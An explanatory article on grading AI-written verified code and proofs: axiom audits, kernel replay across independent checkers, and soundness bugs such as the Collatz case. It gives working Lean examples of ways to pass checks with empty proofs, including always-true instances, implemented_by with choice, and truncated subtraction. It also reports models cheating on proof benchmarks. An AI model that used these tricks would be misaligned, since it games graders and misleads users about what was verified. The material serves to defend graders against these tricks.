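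This makes no difference to a grader that allows all three standard axioms, but it matters to anyone who has promised a shorter list, as this website had. Under 4.36.0, eight theorems in three of its files relied on more than the promised axioms. The published checking instructions still finished without an error, because most only printed the axiom list without comparing it with anything. Adding a choice-free proof of the missing fact to each file fixed the problem.

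Lean can make the comparison itself:

```
/-- info: 'first_kept' does not depend on any axioms -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms first_kept
```

If the output differs from the comment, Lean reports an error. The expected text has to be in a file that the model cannot edit. A published list should also include the Lean version that produced it. Only one of the website's 25 sets of instructions included the version.

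After a 2018 update, Rocq's `Print Assumptions` also gave false alarms, listing axioms for some definitions that did not depend on any.

### Judging an axiom that stands for a known result

Sometimes a proof needs a published theorem that nobody has yet proved in the proof assistant. Rute would not rule out adding an axiom for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but estimates that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

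Suppose a model verifies a program that tests whether a 64-bit number is prime. The program uses the Miller–Rabin test, which checks certain congruences modulo $n$ for a chosen base. Number theorists have established, partly by long computations, that no composite number below $2^{64}$ passes the test for all of the first twelve primes as bases. The model adds this as an axiom:

```
axiom prime_of_strong (n : Nat) (h : n < 2^64)
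    (hs : ∀ a ∈ [2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31, 37],
      StrongProbablePrime a n) :
    IsPrime n
```

The audit prints only the name `prime_of_strong`, so the reviewer has to look up the statement. The statement resembles the published result but omits the condition that $n$ is greater than 1. Any two integers are congruent modulo 1, so 1 passes the test for every base. The axiom therefore implies that 1 is prime, which contradicts the definition of a prime and makes every statement provable. Adding the hypothesis `1 < n` fixes the axiom. Trying the axiom on the smallest inputs would have exposed the error in seconds.

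The reviewer should also check whether the axiom mentions the program's own functions. A known theorem concerns mathematical objects such as primes and congruences, so an axiom that mentions those functions probably assumes part of what the model had to prove. Even with the axiom in this example, the model has to prove that its code computes `StrongProbablePrime` correctly.

A theorem that is true elsewhere can be false in Lean, even if it is copied correctly. In some programming languages, a function from lists to lists that works for every element type cannot inspect that type, so transforming each element before or after applying the function gives the same result. The Lean manual shows that adding this rule as an axiom makes Lean inconsistent. With `Classical.choice`, an author can break the rule by defining a function that returns an empty list if the elements are natural numbers and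 otherwise returns its input.

The author can make the known result a hypothesis of the final theorem instead of declaring it as an axiom. The theorem then states explicitly that the program is correct if the result holds. But hypotheses don't appear in the axiom list, as in the earlier sorting example, so the grader still has to compare the theorem with the original task.

### What the list leaves out

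`#print axioms` reports what Lean has recorded about a proof, so it cannot detect a proof that bypassed the recording. Lean's debugging option `debug.skipKernelTC` skips the kernel's check and relies on the larger, less reliable part of Lean that runs tactics. People have used it to produce proofs of "false" that depend on no axioms.

Tactics are programs that can also tamper with the environment, Lean's internal store of accepted definitions and theorems. In 2023, Jannis Limperg wrote a tactic that created a proof of "false" without anything showing in the axiom list. Rechecking the proof in a separate process catches both methods.

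A grader can also miss problems if its axiom check covers the wrong set of theorems. The `lake check` command in recent versions of Lean prints one list of axioms for everything it exports, including Lean's core library. Artificial Wasteland found that the list names all three standard axioms even for a project whose only theorem uses none. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the manual page for a proof-checking service, describes an option that lets chosen helper theorems contain `sorry`. The option also makes the service ignore forbidden axioms inside those theorems, so anyone who uses it has to audit those theorems separately.

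Most importantly, the axiom list doesn't show what the theorem means. A model that redefines `Ordered`, as in the sorting example, can pass the audit without using any axioms. None of the 26 files that Artificial Wasteland examined used `sorry`, an added axiom or native evaluation, and six kernels accepted all of them. Artificial Wasteland still had to correct thirteen statements on its pages that claimed more than the files prove.

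## Finding definitions that empty a proof of meaning

A model can get a proof past every kernel and the axiom audit by redefining a word or symbol in the theorem, because a kernel checks only that the proof follows from the definitions, not that the definitions are sensible.

### Instances that always answer "true"

In Lean, the meaning of `<` depends on the type of the values on either side. An author sets it with an instance, a declaration that supplies an operation for a particular type. Any relation will do, since Lean does not require `<` to behave like an ordering. This file gives `<` the always-true meaning that an earlier example gave to "less than or equal":

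```
instance (priority := 2000) : LT Float := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩

theorem oops : (5.0 : Float) < 1.0 := trivial
```

The instance ignores both numbers. Lean already has a genuine ordering for floating-point numbers, but standard instances have a priority of about 1000, and Lean tries the instance with the highest priority first. After the first line, `5.0 < 1.0` means "true", and its proof is one word long.

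Ye and colleagues screen for such instances with two rules. One flags an instance whose body ignores its arguments, and the other flags a priority that overrides a standard instance. If only one rule flags the instance, a language model checks the surrounding code to determine whether it is legitimate. If both do, as they would here, the grader rejects the instance without this check.

A check for unused arguments would miss a body such as `fun a b => a = a ∧ b = b`, which uses both arguments but is still always true. A broader rule would reject every new instance of a library operation on a library type, since AI-generated code rarely needs its own ordering for floating-point numbers. The trick does not carry over to Verus or Dafny, because Rust, the language Verus verifies, already forbids a package from defining such an instance when both the operation and the type come from other packages,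 and Dafny's operators have fixed meanings.

An instance affects only statements that Lean reads after it, in the same file or in files that import it. A grader can therefore protect a specification by keeping it in a file that does not import the model's code.

A related pattern concerns the procedure that the tactic `decide` runs. A model can supply one that returns "true" without computing anything:

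```
instance : DecidableEq (Nat → Nat) := fun _ _ => .isTrue sorry
```

This instance declares any two functions on the natural numbers equal. But Lean requires a proof along with the answer `isTrue`, so the model had to write `sorry`, which an axiom audit will detect. The audit will miss this pattern only if the proposition is easy to prove, for example because a vacuous definition of an ordering has already made it trivial.

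The test `==` has no such protection, because it returns a plain true-or-false value and Lean does not require a proof that it matches actual equality. Suppose a specification requires `decode (encode x) == x` for a data type that the model defines. If the model also defines `==` to return `true` for every pair, any encoder satisfies the specification.

### The function proved and the function run

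Ye and colleagues consider a different pattern the most consequential. It uses `implemented_by`, a Lean attribute that makes the compiled program call one function while proofs are about another. Lean's documentation gives a legitimate use, a faster comparison of two arrays that first checks whether they share a memory address.

An earlier example used the attribute together with `native_decide` to prove a false statement, which left an extra axiom in the list. The version below adds no extra axiom, and its theorem is true. The task is to write a function that returns the cost of the cheapest path between two points of a graph:

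```
open Classical in
@[implemented_by bellmanFord]
noncomputable def cost (g : Graph) (s t : Node) : Nat :=
  if h : ∃ c, IsMinCost g s t c then h.choose else 0

theorem cost_correct (g : Graph) (s t : Node)
    (h : ∃ c, IsMinCost g s t c) : IsMinCost g s t (cost g s t) := by
  rw [cost, dif_pos h]
  exact h.choose_spec
```

The definition of `cost` amounts to "whatever the specification requires". If a minimum cost exists, `choose` picks it using the standard axiom `Classical.choice`. The axiom gives no method for finding the number, so Lean cannot compile the definition, and the author has to mark it `noncomputable`.

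The proof is just as empty. It unfolds the definition and applies `choose_spec`, the fact that a chosen value has the property for which it was chosen, without using any facts about graphs. When the program runs, every call goes to `bellmanFord`, a real algorithm that appears in no theorem, so the file would still compile if `bellmanFord` returned 7 for every graph.

A stricter specification might also require the model to prove that a minimum exists whenever there is a path. This proof is still far easier than verifying the algorithm, because every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member.

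Ye and colleagues encountered this while developing Vero, in a repository of shortest-path code called `dijkstar`. They ran the submission and the reference code on 20,440 generated graphs and found no difference in output. Testing could not expose the problem because the running code was good, as far as anyone could tell, but the proof was about something other than that code. A user would have received well-tested code with a "verified" label that added no assurance beyond the tests.

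A better specification does not help either. Suppose the specification is $Q(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the output, and the model defines $f(x)$ as some $y$ that satisfies it. Then

$$\forall x.\; (\exists y.\; Q(x, y)) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

holds for every possible $Q$. If the author of the task adds a clause, the definition of $f$ changes with it and the same proof works.

If the specification $Q$ allows exactly one output per input, no specification written in Lean's logic can be satisfied by an honest algorithm $g$ but not by the empty definition $f$. Both satisfy $Q$, so they return the same output on every input. Lean's logic treats two such functions as equal, so anything true of $g$ is also true of $f$.

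The defence therefore has to be in the grader. Vero's grader now checks for `implemented_by` in the files where the model writes its code, and fails every specification in the run if it finds the attribute. This barely restricts models that aren't trying to cheat, because they can write the algorithm as the definition itself. A model could still submit the `noncomputable` definition without the attribute, but then there is no program to run, and a grader that compiles and runs the code will detect that.

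*Maestro* (2026), a multi-agent system for writing Lean code and proofs, also uses prompts that forbid the attribute and require an implementation that Lean can compile. The invented axioms in curve25519-dalek showed that a prompt alone is weak protection, so a program should check both conditions.

Projects that need a faster function at run time can use Lean's `csimp` attribute, which makes the same kind of substitution but requires a proof that the two functions are equal.

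### The same gap in other tools

Most verified programs contain some code that differs from what the proofs describe. Jam (2021), in *Bypass lean functions with lean functions at runtime?*, gives the example of addition in Lean, which has a slow definition that is easy to reason about but runs as fast C++ code in the compiled program. The `extern` attribute links the two versions, and according to Lean's *Foreign Function Interface*, the user is responsible for keeping them consistent. A grader that bans `implemented_by` should also ban new uses of `extern`. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that users of a compiled Lean program also have to trust the C compiler.

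Rocq users usually run verified code by extraction, which translates definitions into a language such as OCaml. The directive `Extract Constant` replaces a definition with OCaml text, which Rocq copies without checking what it does. Users often replace Rocq's unlimited natural numbers this way with machine integers, which are much faster but can overflow. A model could prove a theorem about a definition, then use the same directive to substitute any OCaml program for that definition. The directive does not appear in the output of `Print Assumptions`, so a grader has to search for it.

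Dafny's `{:extern}` and Verus's `external_body` create the same gap, but a search for unproved assumptions already covers them. Dafny also lets an author give a function a separate body for execution, in a `by method` block, and requires a proof that the two bodies give the same result.

Some tools create the gap openly. *PastaLean* (2026) describes a translator that turns each Python function into two Lean functions, one for proofs and one for running. The provable version uses exact numbers and the runnable one uses floating-point numbers, so their results can differ. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 in exact arithmetic but not in the usual floating-point arithmetic. No proof connects the two versions, and the only evidence comes from testing the runnable one against the original Python code. This evidence is similar to that in the `dijkstar` case, but here the provable version is a real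 translation of the program, and users know about the gap.

A solution that takes more work is to prove theorems about the program that actually runs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this for the library behind the messaging app Signal. They wrote a formal description of what each processor instruction does, and their agents proved security properties of the unmodified machine code. This removes the need to trust a compiler, but somebody has to check the description of the processor.

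### Two demonstrations made on purpose

In Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, a reader can compare seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. One is an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4. An axiom audit exposes two others, which use an invented axiom and a `sorry`, and rechecking the stored proof exposes a fourth, which switches off the kernel's check. The remaining three pass every automated check, including a separately written kernel:

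| What the file appears to prove | Why the statement is true |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | The numbers belong to a type whose only member is 0, so both sides are 0 |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | A new instance makes `+` add an extra 1 |
| 1 is prime | The definition of "prime" omits the condition that the number is at least 2 |

A reviewer can find these three only by reading the code. For the altered `+`, the command `#synth Add Nat` helps by printing the instance that Lean is using.

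The other demonstration needs no new definition. The Goldbach conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the version for even numbers $n \geq 6$ and odd primes $p$ and $q$, and replaces the condition $p + q = n$ with

$$(p + q) - n = 0$$

For ordinary integers, the two conditions are equivalent. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and the new condition requires only that $p + q$ be at most $n$. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every $n$, since their sum is 6.

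Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true as written. Karazoupis then checked the pair (3, 3) against the real conjecture for 999,998 even numbers, and it worked only for 6.

An experienced Lean user would probably spot this trick, because truncated subtraction is a well-known trap. Software can also contain it by accident. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written verified Lean code, lists it among the causes of wrong programs. In a specification, truncated subtraction can remove a requirement. For natural numbers, `0 ≤ balance - amount` is always true, even for a withdrawal of 100 from an account that holds 50.

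### Testing definitions on examples

The quickest defence against a misleading definition is to try it on a few cases with known answers. For the sorting task, a grader could compile these lines with the model's definitions:

```
example : Ordered [1, 2] := by decide
example : ¬ Ordered [2, 1] := by decide
```

If the model has made `Ordered` true of every list, the first line passes and the second fails. A grader therefore needs examples that should be false as well as examples that should be true. The number 1 is enough to expose the false definition of "prime". Karazoupis shows the discrepancy in the Goldbach statement by evaluating the pair at 20, which gives 3 + 3 = 6.

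*Formal*, a small checking tool, applies the idea to models of existing code. The person who writes a Lean model lists some inputs, and the tool runs both the model and the real program on them. Negative numbers are worth including because languages handle them differently. For example, −7 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 2 in Lean and −1 in C.

Examples don't help if the definition can't be evaluated, as with `cost`. They can also miss a definition that is wrong only in rare cases.

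### Reading what the statement depends on

A person can judge a theorem's meaning by reading only part of a project. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that lists the parts to read. The tool starts with the theorem and adds everything its statement mentions. For each definition on the list, it adds everything the definition's type and body mention. It leaves out the proofs of theorems, because the kernel has checked them and they cannot change what a statement means.

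In three mathematics projects made up mostly of proofs, this shortened the list by 94% to 99% on average. In a project about XMSS, a digital signature scheme, the average was only 27.3%, because much of the project is definitions. Verified software will often resemble the XMSS project, since the program itself is a set of definitions.

The table shows how much remains to read in five cases. The counts are not strictly comparable, because some start from everything a project imports and others from what one theorem uses.

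| Project | Total | Left to read |
|---|---|---|
| One theorem on Brownian motion | 227 declarations | 14 |
| One XMSS lemma | 25 declarations | 18 |
| OpenAI's result on hyperbolic groups | 4,550 declarations | 24 |
| Axiom's classification of finite simple groups | over 250,000 lines | about 5,600 |
| Signal's machine code | about 6.5 million lines | about 26,000 |

The figures for the simple groups come from Xena, and those for hyperbolic groups from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*. OpenAI's paper on hyperbolic groups claims that a certain two-dimensional shape exists, but the Lean statement does not require the shape to be two-dimensional, as OpenAI's own notes disclose. The model Astra had access to the whole project and still reported that the Lean statement matched the claim. With a list of the 24 declarations, Shen and colleagues could check each one and confirm that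 none restricts the dimension. They have not yet finished testing whether such a list makes model reviewers more reliable in general.

Reading lists of this kind leave out definitions from the standard library. The list for the Goldbach statement would not include the definition of subtraction, so the reader has to know already how it behaves. The lists do show overriding instances, if the tool builds each list after Lean has worked out which instance each symbol uses. They would also include the definition of `cost`, and a reader could see that it only restates the specification.

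Model judges are useful for deciding what a person should read first. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), people confirmed 111 of 116 Lean statements that model judges had accepted as faithful. That is a good rate for honest translations, but it does not show how accurate the judges would be against a model that has learned to exploit them. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating textbooks into Lean, uses model reviewers only for sorting, because they may share the errors of the model that wrote the statements. A human expert checks every statement that the system then has to prove.

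Human review finds problems that no automated check reports. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared Lean versions of twenty research papers with the originals. All of the Lean versions compiled without a `sorry`, but the experts found 21 statements that differed in meaning from the source.

Such a review can be limited to what has changed since the last one. The system in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) keeps a snapshot of the approved statements and definitions. A program compares each new version with the snapshot and reports any change to a hypothesis, a conclusion, a definition's body or a required instance. A model then judges whether each change is faithful to the source, and asks the user only if the proof seems to need an assumption that the source doesn't contain.

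## Replaying proofs in independent kernels

Someone who has read every definition behind a theorem still relies on Lean's report that the kernel accepted the proof. A submission can interfere with that report because Lean runs code from the submitted files while building them. A grader therefore has to check the finished proof again in an environment that the submitted code cannot affect.

### Why a successful build is weak evidence

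Lean users can write new tactics, define new syntax, change how Lean reads the word `theorem`, or write code that runs as soon as another file imports it. This code has the same access to memory and disk as Lean itself. The Lean Language Reference warns that building a determined attacker's library without protection can compromise the whole computer, after which no further check can be trusted. For example, the code could replace the installed copy of Lean with one that accepts every proof.

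Simpler methods are usually enough to get a false proof accepted. For example, the proof can pass an axiom audit if a tactic tampers with Lean's store of accepted results or if an option switches off the kernel's check.

In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that let submitted code make the Lean kernel accept any theorem. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug gave attackers no new capability, because the code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get an invalid proof accepted.

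Ordinary software bugs can also produce a false report. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean's editor with blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof. The bug was in a function that extracts substrings, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

### Sandbox, export, replay

The remedy has four steps:

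1. Build the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the build can read and change.
2. Export the finished proof to a plain data file that contains no code to run.
3. Start a clean process that reads the file and passes every definition and proof to the kernel.
4. Give the same file to kernels that other people wrote separately.

The export matters because Lean normally stores its results in `.olean` files, which it loads directly into memory. `leanchecker`, formerly `lean4checker`, can replay these files through the official kernel. This catches theorems that a tactic added without the kernel checking them, and the manual recommends it as a routine check. But `leanchecker` does not validate the format of an `.olean` file, so an attacker can craft one with invalid pointers that makes the checker give a wrong result.

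Submitted code can still tamper with the exported file, but the kernels check whatever proof is in the file, and the grader compares the statement in that file with the trusted one. A forged export can therefore pass only if it contains a valid proof of the right theorem.

Comparator, the tool that matches a submission's statement against the original, carries out these steps. Reservoir's *Comparator* lists the conditions for its guarantee. The user must not have compiled the submission before, because that build could have altered the trusted statement. The user must also control the project's build configuration, run comparator without administrator rights, and trust the sandbox to be secure. The sandbox program has one known hole that needs a workaround until Linux 7.1 fixes it. The example configuration disables the second kernel, nanoda, so a grader has to enable it.

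Since version 4.35, Lean can also replay a project with a single command, `lake check`. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes its two modes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. By default, the command exports the project and runs the official kernel on it inside a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option adds four more kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of continuing with a possibly wrong answer.

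The number of kernels matters less than how much they have in common:

| Checker | What it is | What it shares with another checker |
|---|---|---|
| `leanchecker` | The official C++ kernel, run on its own | All of the official kernel's checking code |
| nanoda | A kernel in Rust by Chris Bailey | The logic, but not the code |
| lean4lean | A kernel in Lean by Mario Carneiro | The official kernel's method for data types |
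| con-leche | A kernel in Lean with a proof of consistency | Lean's compiler, with lean4lean |
| con-ron | A translation of con-leche into Rust | con-leche's algorithm |

Rocq also has a separate checker, `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`). It reads compiled libraries in a fresh process, without running any tactics, and can list the axioms it finds. It protects against a tactic or plug-in that tampers with the main program. However, it reuses most of the kernel's code, so it is closer to `leanchecker` than to nanoda and will usually repeat the kernel's mistakes.

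### The Collatz "disproof"

In July 2026 a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture got through a sandbox, an export and two kernels. The conjecture holds that the earlier `3n + 1` loop ends for every starting number. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Ramana Kumar published the "disproof" on 25 July. An AI had helped to write it, and it contained no `sorry`. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

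The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists every way to build a value. A list, for example, is either empty or an element followed by a shorter list. An inductive type is nested if it refers to itself inside another type, as with a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel generates an auxiliary type for the inner part, here the list of trees.

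Such an outer type can have a phantom parameter, one that none of its fields mention. The auxiliary type omitted these parameters, so the kernel never checked the arguments supplied for them. A nonsensical argument could go unnoticed, and Kumar's proof used one to derive "false". De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a contradiction in Lean's logic.

The part of Lean that translates source text for the kernel does check these arguments. Kumar's proof avoided that check by having a program send the declaration directly to the kernel. Some people suggested forbidding such programs. De Moura objects that an attacker could still write compiled files by hand or change memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad declarations.

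Kumar's repository also passed nanoda, because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but it failed to verify the type name in a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a record. The skipped argument contained an expression that exploited this bug.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The copy of nanoda that accepted the "disproof" was a week old, so an up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected it on the day Kumar published it, three days before Lean's own kernel could.

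Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs of this kind.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the exploit worked even through comparator, and urges anyone who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. Adding lean4lean would not have helped, because Carneiro had ported its handling of inductive types, including the bug, from the official kernel. Carneiro is proving lean4lean correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

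Freezing the versions of a grader's tools keeps results comparable but leaves their bugs unfixed. A grader can keep the version of Lean that a project needs and update the checkers separately. It should also store the exported proofs so that it can re-check the ones it accepted when somebody fixes a checker. Lean's developers now follow nanoda's changes daily, and their public comparator service runs nanoda by default.

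Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon found more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel by searching it with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six fixes for them. An attacker could reach these bugs only by running a program during the build, and nanoda caught all of them. De Moura's second postmortem, published on 24 August, covers the wider bug hunt. People using Claude had already found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel in early 2026.

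*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that for years before that, people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel. The sudden increase is probably due more to better searching than to worse kernels. The same models can help both maintainers and attackers, although Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew a different conclusion from the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that storing whole proofs for a second program to check isn't worth the memory. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case the second checker had failed too.

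Isabelle follows an older design by Robin Milner, in which the programming language allows only the kernel's functions to create a value of the type "theorem". If a theorem exists, every step of its proof must have passed the kernel's checks, so nobody needs to keep the proof.

Paulson also objects to the size of Lean's kernel. Isabelle's kernel contains a few basic principles, and its developers use them to construct recursive functions and data types outside the kernel. If a construction contains a mistake, the kernel rejects the faulty step. Lean's kernel itself includes rules for inductive types, and a mistake in those rules can make "false" provable. Paulson attributes a number of Rocq's soundness bugs to similar rules for pattern matching and recursive functions.

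Paulson's remark about the record of independent checkers has not held up well. When it appeared on 30 July, an up-to-date nanoda already rejected the mistake that Lean's kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every bug found with OpenAI's system. He does not mention Paulson in his post, but he argues that independent checking still works, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs.

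A weaker version of the remark still holds. In all these cases, someone was looking for a bug and knew that the proof was false. No published case involves two kernels disagreeing about a proof that everyone had believed.

The point about kernel size is stronger, and Lean's developers seem to accept part of it. They have begun a renovation that should make the official kernel simpler. Breitner also wrote a tool that reconstructs Lean's inductive types from five very basic ones, with proofs that the usual rules hold. This is close to the work Paulson recommends, but the tool is a separate program and doesn't change Lean's kernel.

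Stored proofs have another advantage for a grader, which Paulson's comparison leaves out. In Milner's design, the evidence for a theorem is that a certain process created it. If that process has also run a model's code, the grader has to trust the programming language and its run-time system to have kept that code separate from the kernel. An exported proof can instead be checked by a different program on a different machine. Paulson recommends HOL Light and HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, and calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the ultimate choice. Kumar, who published the Collatz "disproof", helped develop Candle.

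### Kernels with a proof of their own

Adding more kernels makes it harder to find a false proof that passes all of them, but any of them may still contain a bug. A verified kernel comes with a proof that it never accepts "false" as a theorem. Breitner began working towards a verified kernel on 30 July, initially with a different plan, which was to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler system of set theory. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

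Con-leche does that work once, in advance. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof follows a method by Carneiro that gives every Lean type $t$ a set $[t]$ and every term $e$ a value $[e]$. If con-leche accepts that $e$ has type $t$, then

$$[e] \in [t]$$

In Lean, a proof of a proposition is a term whose type is that proposition. The set for "false" is empty, because "false" should have no proofs. If con-leche accepted a proof $e$ of "false", then $[e]$ would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible. The argument covers both programming mistakes like the one in the Collatz case and the possibility that Lean's logic contains a contradiction.

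The guarantee from con-leche's proof depends on three assumptions. The set theory must be consistent, and no proof can remove this kind of assumption entirely, since Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Finally, as with any verified program, someone has to confirm that the theorem means what readers think it means.

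Con-leche is a Lean program, so trusting it also means trusting Lean's compiler and run-time system. A bug in either could make the running program differ from the verified one. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and proved with a tool named Aeneas that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof that relied on a compiler bug would have to pass both kernels, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that the Lean and Rust compilers share such a bug. A mistake in the set-theoretic argument would still affect both kernels.

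The first famous case for these kernels came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to read in a day.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file. Two tools confirmed that its theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, which experts had vetted long before. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers then accepted the exported proof, and malicious code in the source could not interfere with these checks.

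This case was very favourable for a grader. The statement takes one line and uses only definitions from a reviewed library, so almost all the remaining doubt was about the proof. Verified software often leaves more doubt about the specification, which takes days to read, than about the proof, which a kernel can check in seconds.

### What replay costs

The checks on the Riemann proof also give the best public figures for the cost of replay. The log by Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows where things stood on the evening of the announcement:

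| Check | Result | Time or problem |
|---|---|---|
| Current con-leche | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| nanoda | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted | 5 of 175,187 files needed a higher step limit |
| Official kernel, on the export | Still running | Uses a single thread |
| con-leche and con-ron from Lean 4.36 | Declined | No support for one data type in the proof |
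| lean4lean from Lean 4.36 | Could not run | Cannot read the core library of Lean 4.33 |

Nanoda used up to 37 hours of processor time in total, and con-leche used at most about 3.5 hours. The export takes up 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed. Sutherland recommends about 50 GB of memory for con-leche and 100 GB for comparator. Paulson is right that stored proofs are a burden at this scale, but certainty about the Riemann hypothesis is well worth a few minutes on a large server.

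Compiling such a library can be a bigger obstacle than replaying it. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean has 13 million lines, and the mathematician who wrote the Xena post ran out of memory compiling it. It compiled on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. These are the machine's specifications, not a measured minimum for the build, and replay may need quite different resources. For the Riemann proof, people can download the export and skip the build.

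Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads, and needs about 30% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel. Few verified programs come near that size, and a typical benchmark submission is far smaller. A grader that has already checked the libraries a submission builds on can in principle skip them and replay only the new part, as long as the model cannot change those libraries.

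De Moura concedes that the current method does not scale to very large projects. One Lean repository has more than 50 million lines, and some people propose libraries of over a billion. The exports need a more compact format, and the external kernels need a way to check only what has changed.

The last two rows of Sutherland's table matter even for small proofs. The bundled versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without finding a mistake because they did not support one of the proof's data types, and they signalled this with a special exit code. Five of the lean4lean checks hit a step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it. When Sonny ran nanoda on the file that switches off the kernel's check, nanoda crashed instead of rejecting the proof normally. A grader should accept a proof only if the kernel explicitly accepts it, and should record rejections, crashes, time-outs and unsupported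 features separately. A grader that treated all of these as cheating would have failed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What solver-based verifiers have instead

Dafny and Verus rely on the solver's answer alone, so a second kernel has nothing to replay. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* shows the risk. A misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a widely used solver, could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. TBTL, a company that builds a verifier for such programs, found the bug while testing its own tool and fixed it.

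The closest equivalent to replay is a proof certificate, a record of the solver's reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a solver reports that these four statements cannot all be true:

$$a \vee b,\quad a \vee \neg b,\quad \neg a \vee b,\quad \neg a \vee \neg b$$

A certificate could consist of three steps. First, the first two statements together imply $a$, because one of them would fail if $a$ were false. Second, the last two imply $\neg a$ in the same way. Third, $a$ and $\neg a$ contradict each other. For a large formula, the solver may have searched through millions of possibilities to find such steps, but the checker only has to confirm each step.

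Lean's tactic `bv_decide` relies on certificates of this kind. Isabelle rebuilds a solver's result as an ordinary proof that its own kernel checks. The formulas from Dafny and Verus are harder to certify because they mix arithmetic, data structures and statements about all values of a variable. Some solvers can produce certificates for parts of this mix, but Verus does not use them.

A certificate would also cover only the solver's work. If Verus translated a Rust function into the wrong formula, a valid certificate would still prove the wrong claim. In Lean, the kernel checks the theorem itself, without such a translation.

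A grader can get some of the benefit of an independent kernel by saving the formulas that the verifier sends to Z3 and giving them to a different solver. If the second solver agrees, the result is less likely to be due to a bug in Z3. The second solver often gives no answer, because the developers of Dafny and Verus tuned the formulas for Z3. An error in translating the program into formulas would also affect both solvers.

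The grader should rerun the verifier on a clean machine with its own settings instead of accepting a log from the model's session. A Verus project, like a Lean project, needs a sandbox for this because Rust packages can contain build scripts and macros that run during compilation. If a task doesn't need new build scripts or macros, the grader can reject any submission that adds them.

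## How often models take shortcuts

Published rates of shortcuts in verified code range from zero to 27%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers counted, so a rate means little without its denominator and its definition of a shortcut. The tested models also have successors by now, so the figures are better evidence of tendencies than of current rates.

### With and without a cheat checker

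In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) measured how often models cheat with and without access to a tool that detects cheating. They took 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator, and removed the human-written proofs. The models worked in ordinary coding agents, with a short prompt that told them not to use `assume` or `admit`, add axioms or unproved lemmas, or change contracts or executable code. The prompt also told them to run the tool before finishing and fix anything it reported.

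Without the checker, Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. With it, every model stayed below 1.5%. The prohibitions presumably remained in the prompt both times, so the drop came from the checker. The experiment cannot show whether the checker worked by pointing out violations that the model had not noticed or by making clear that a violation would not pass.

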